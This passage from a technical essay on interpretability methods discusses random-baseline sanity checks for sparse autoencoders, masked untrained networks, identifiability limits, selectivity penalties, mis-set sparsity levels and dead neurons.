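Interpretability scores for built-in features have the same weakness. Neurons in the TopK transformer trained on children's stories scored well above those in an equally wide dense model, but both models were trained. An untrained network with the same width and TopK limit might also have many neurons that respond to single words, and its score would show how much of the TopK transformer's score depends on learning. Tests that measure damage to a model's predictions are less affected, because an untrained network has no useful predictions to damage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights is of this kind, since a rule passes only if it repairs a rise in the loss.

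### SAEs with random parts

In their sanity checks for SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three partly random baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns.
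- With a frozen encoder, random weights decide which inputs excite each feature, and the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were compared on reconstruction and on a causal editing test. An edit might transfer features from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

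| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored close to the fully trained SAE on automated interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). On a test of predicting a concept from a single feature, the frozen-decoder SAE and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

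These results are good evidence that the benchmarks cannot certify an SAE's features. But the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and t a useful direction at right angles to it. The direction

0.8r + 0.6t

is allowed, because its cosine similarity with r is 0.8, and its similarity with t is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore learn a good deal about where to point. Its high scores show that the benchmarks don't require precise directions, not that random directions are just as good. The fully frozen decoder tests that stronger claim, and it did clearly worse on both measures in the table. Even its editing score owes something to learning, because the test trains a mask to choose which features to transfer.

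Only part of this criticism applies to built-in features. Changing an SAE's directions doesn't change the language model, so if very different directions score equally well, we can't tell from the scores which ones the model uses. In Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer, the directions are as arbitrary as those of a frozen decoder, but the MLPs learned to use them and receive no other input. Random directions that do well in an SAE therefore don't discredit the ParityTransformer's features, but they do make its probing and interpretability scores weak evidence for those features. They also give no reason to expect the same directions in a dense model.

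### Masks that make untrained networks work

Networks with random weights can also perform useful tasks once selected weights are deleted. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) used masks to delete weights from untrained networks and left the remaining weights unchanged. The masked networks recognised handwritten digits with 86 percent accuracy and sorted small photographs into ten classes with 41 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) found a masked network inside a large untrained one that matched the accuracy of a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on the much harder ImageNet photographs.

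Masks can also make language networks with random weights perform well. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused one layer's random weights throughout a translation model, with a different mask for each layer. With trained embeddings, the model reached 98 percent of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92 percent of a larger trained transformer's score on another.

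Choosing a mask is a form of training. Suppose a task needs a connection of strength 0.7, and the network has four parallel routes with random weights of 0.5, 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4. Deleting the last two leaves exactly 0.7. Twenty routes would give about a million combinations, so a search could usually find one very close to the required strength.

Results like these led Drori to worry about pruning. In the discussion of the replication, one commenter asked whether they were just examples of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that train well on their own. The commenter compared this to finding a usable screw among enough random pieces of metal, which wouldn't prove that a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. Drori answered that lottery tickets are still trained, whereas the masked networks keep their random weights, and the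 commenter accepted the correction.

If a search can find a mask that makes a random network work, then finding a working circuit in a trained network is not evidence that training put it there. This does not prove that circuits in trained networks are meaningless, but researchers need to compare them with what the same search finds in an untrained network. *Break It Down* (2023) includes this control, and explains that if the search succeeded equally well on random models, the subnetworks' behaviour would not reflect anything the original model had learned. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) similarly holds that an ideal probe should be accurate on a trained model and inaccurate on one with reset weights.

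*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a weaker control, comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size. This can show that the circuit performs better than one chosen at random, but a search that considers many circuits and keeps the best should pass this test even when it finds nothing real. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead tests a pruning method on two small networks compiled from known programs, one of which reverses a list, so the researchers can compare the circuits it finds with the correct ones.

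A search has less freedom when the circuit is small. A mask over a large network's weights involves millions of yes-or-no choices, while choosing 30 nodes out of 20,000, as in Drori's nonsense task, is equivalent to about 321 such choices. That was still enough to fit the task, presumably because the nodes already carried useful information. The problem therefore affects any circuit found by pruning, in a constrained or dense network, but not claims about single codes or neurons identified without a mask.

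### Why every method has to assume something

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a related problem, no method can find the right features without imposing some structure. In that problem, described in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the data come from a few independent hidden factors, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. A method is given the data but not the factors, and has to learn a representation in which each factor has its own number.

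Suppose x is the position and y the colour, and both follow independent normal distributions with the same variance. Now define

u = (x + y)/√2

v = (x − y)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and normal, with the same variance. Since x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (u − v)/√2, a generator that starts from u and v can produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing u alone changes both position and colour. Someone who has seen only the pictures, however many, cannot tell which pair of factors produced them.

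The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density, though the transformations are more complicated when the factors aren't normal. There are always infinitely many alternative sets of factors in which every new factor depends on every old one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions about which solutions to prefer, and that these assumptions must match the data. They expect a similar result for factors that aren't independent. Features that are exactly zero most of the time don't have a density, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

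Sparsity is one such assumption, and whether it helps depends on the data. Suppose only one of x and y is nonzero at a time. An input of x = 3 and y = 0, for example, gives u = 2.1 and v = 2.1, so a rule that minimizes the number of nonzero values will select x and y as the features. If x and y are always equal, v is always zero and the same rule will select u and v. A constraint has to impose some structure, but that structure can suit one dataset and be wrong for another.

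Small differences in the assumption about sparsity can greatly change how many features an SAE recovers. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 equally common features, with 20 active on average. A TopK SAE, which limits the number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits only the average over a batch, found a close match for 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent, still far more than the other three kinds of SAE. Limiting every input was evidently the better assumption for these data, although it was not enough to find the rare features.

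The theorem is a serious obstacle to claims about the true factors behind a set of data, but less of one to claims about a network's computational units. It concerns a learner who can only observe, whereas researchers can also change a neuron in a trained network and see what happens. Two networks that produce identical pictures, one from x and y and the other from u and v, would respond differently to a change in a single number.

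Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models, using six methods and seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers could not reliably identify the good models without the true labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a later version of the study, adds that different measures of success do not always agree. These were image autoencoders without TopK limits, so we can't infer from these results how stable the units of a sparse language model are.

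### Training for and against selective neurons

If a constraint merely reveals units, changing it should not change the information in the network very much. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested something close to this in image classifiers. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

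A unit with an average activation of 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. They added this score to the training loss, with a setting that could reward or penalise selective units, and trained 20 networks from different seeds at each setting.

Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In ResNet18, trained on 64-pixel photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy at about its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and the strongest reward lowered it to about 25 percent.

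The network might have moved its selectivity from single units to directions across several units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with a similarity measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. At all but the weakest penalty, networks trained against selectivity differed more from ordinary networks than from one another. The highest selectivity they could find in any direction also fell as the penalty grew. The penalty therefore changed what the networks represented more than changing the random seed did.

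This result suggests that this constraint selects features rather than revealing them. It also shows a limit of ablation. If deleting a cat neuron damages a network, that network depends on the neuron, but another network might have learned to recognise cats without one.

Class selectivity is a narrow measure of readability, though. A unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity could be low even though it is easy to understand. Rewarding selectivity also did not make units sparse. Most were still active on at least 80 percent of inputs when accuracy had already dropped. The drop is therefore weak evidence about how much a TopK limit reduces accuracy.

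### The wrong number of active features

Someone has to choose K in a TopK model, and in SAEs a wrong choice produces wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from five known features, with two active on average. An SAE limited to two active features learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active features. Training moved it away from that solution and mixed features that tended to occur together.

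A simple case shows why. Let A and B be two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when active, and suppose B is present in 80 percent of the inputs that contain A. The SAE may use only one direction at a time:

| Input | Squared error with A and B separate | Squared error with a mixed direction for A + B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together (80%) | 1 | 0 |
| A alone (20%) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.1 |

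The mixed direction reconstructs much better, although it represents neither feature correctly. In a larger experiment, 11 of 50 features were active on average, but the SAE could use only five. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the true features, so judging them by reconstruction would have meant rejecting the true features.

Allowing too many active features also caused mixing, but many features were still correct. An SAE whose limit was lowered from 20 to the correct 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose limit was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

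Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the sparsity level at which an SAE's directions overlap least. This was the true level in their artificial data, and in Gemma-2-2B it matched the level with the best sparse-probing performance. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. The probing result provides only limited support, because random directions did well on a similar test.

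A badly chosen built-in constraint matters more for claims about other networks than for claims about the network trained with it. An SAE with the wrong sparsity limit misdescribes activations that already exist. A transformer trained with only K = 8 active neurons has no earlier features to misdescribe, so its neurons can be its real units whatever K is. But if K is too small, the network can also merge features that usually occur together into one neuron. People might find that neuron readable and not suspect that a network with K = 64 would keep the two features separate. A dense model might also separate them.

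### Dead neurons under extreme sparsity

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) make the stronger claim that interpretability collapse is intrinsic to extreme sparsity. They attached SAEs with 8,192 neurons to an image autoencoder and trained the two together while reducing the number of active neurons from 500 to 50. The images came from the artificial data sets dSprites, which has five known factors, and Shapes3D, which has six.

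With 50 active neurons, 34 percent of neurons were dead (active on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs) on dSprites and 63 percent on Shapes3D. With 500, only 1 and 5 percent were dead. A softer penalty on total activation left even more neurons dead, up to 91 percent on Shapes3D. Another 100 rounds of training revived almost none of them.

But dead neurons are unused rather than unreadable, and it is hard to see why pictures with six factors should need 8,192 neurons. On Shapes3D, the number of neurons closely tied to one factor fell from 905 to 328. By the paper's figures, their share of the live neurons fell only from about 12 percent to 11 percent, so the neurons still in use were nearly as specialised as before. The paper's counts for dSprites contradict each other.

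The image experiment used only one architecture, two sets of simple images and three random seeds, and there is evidence that dead features can be avoided in other settings. In early versions of the ParityTransformer, up to 90 percent of features died. The dead features disappeared when Mack and colleagues standardised each feature's score, using its own running mean and standard deviation, before choosing which features to activate. The main model activates an even smaller share of its features at a time than the image experiment did. However, standardising makes rarely chosen features more likely to be selected, so the number of features in use depends partly on this design choice, not only on how many are needed to model the text.

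### Comparing constrained networks with one another

SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, according to a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose that Korznikov and colleagues cite. Since the SAEs can share one language model, the disagreement must come from the method. If two constrained networks learned different features, each could still compute with its own neurons, so both sets of features could be faithful. Drori's pruning runs don't show how often constrained networks disagree, because they varied the search inside a single network.

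The TopK transformers trained on children's stories are a good starting point. They share a seed, so researchers could match neurons between the models with K = 8 and K = 64 and attribute most of the difference to K. Researchers would have to match each neuron by its effect on predictions as well as by the words that activate it, because untrained networks can also have features for single words. Training the same models from a second seed would show how much difference to expect when K stays the same.
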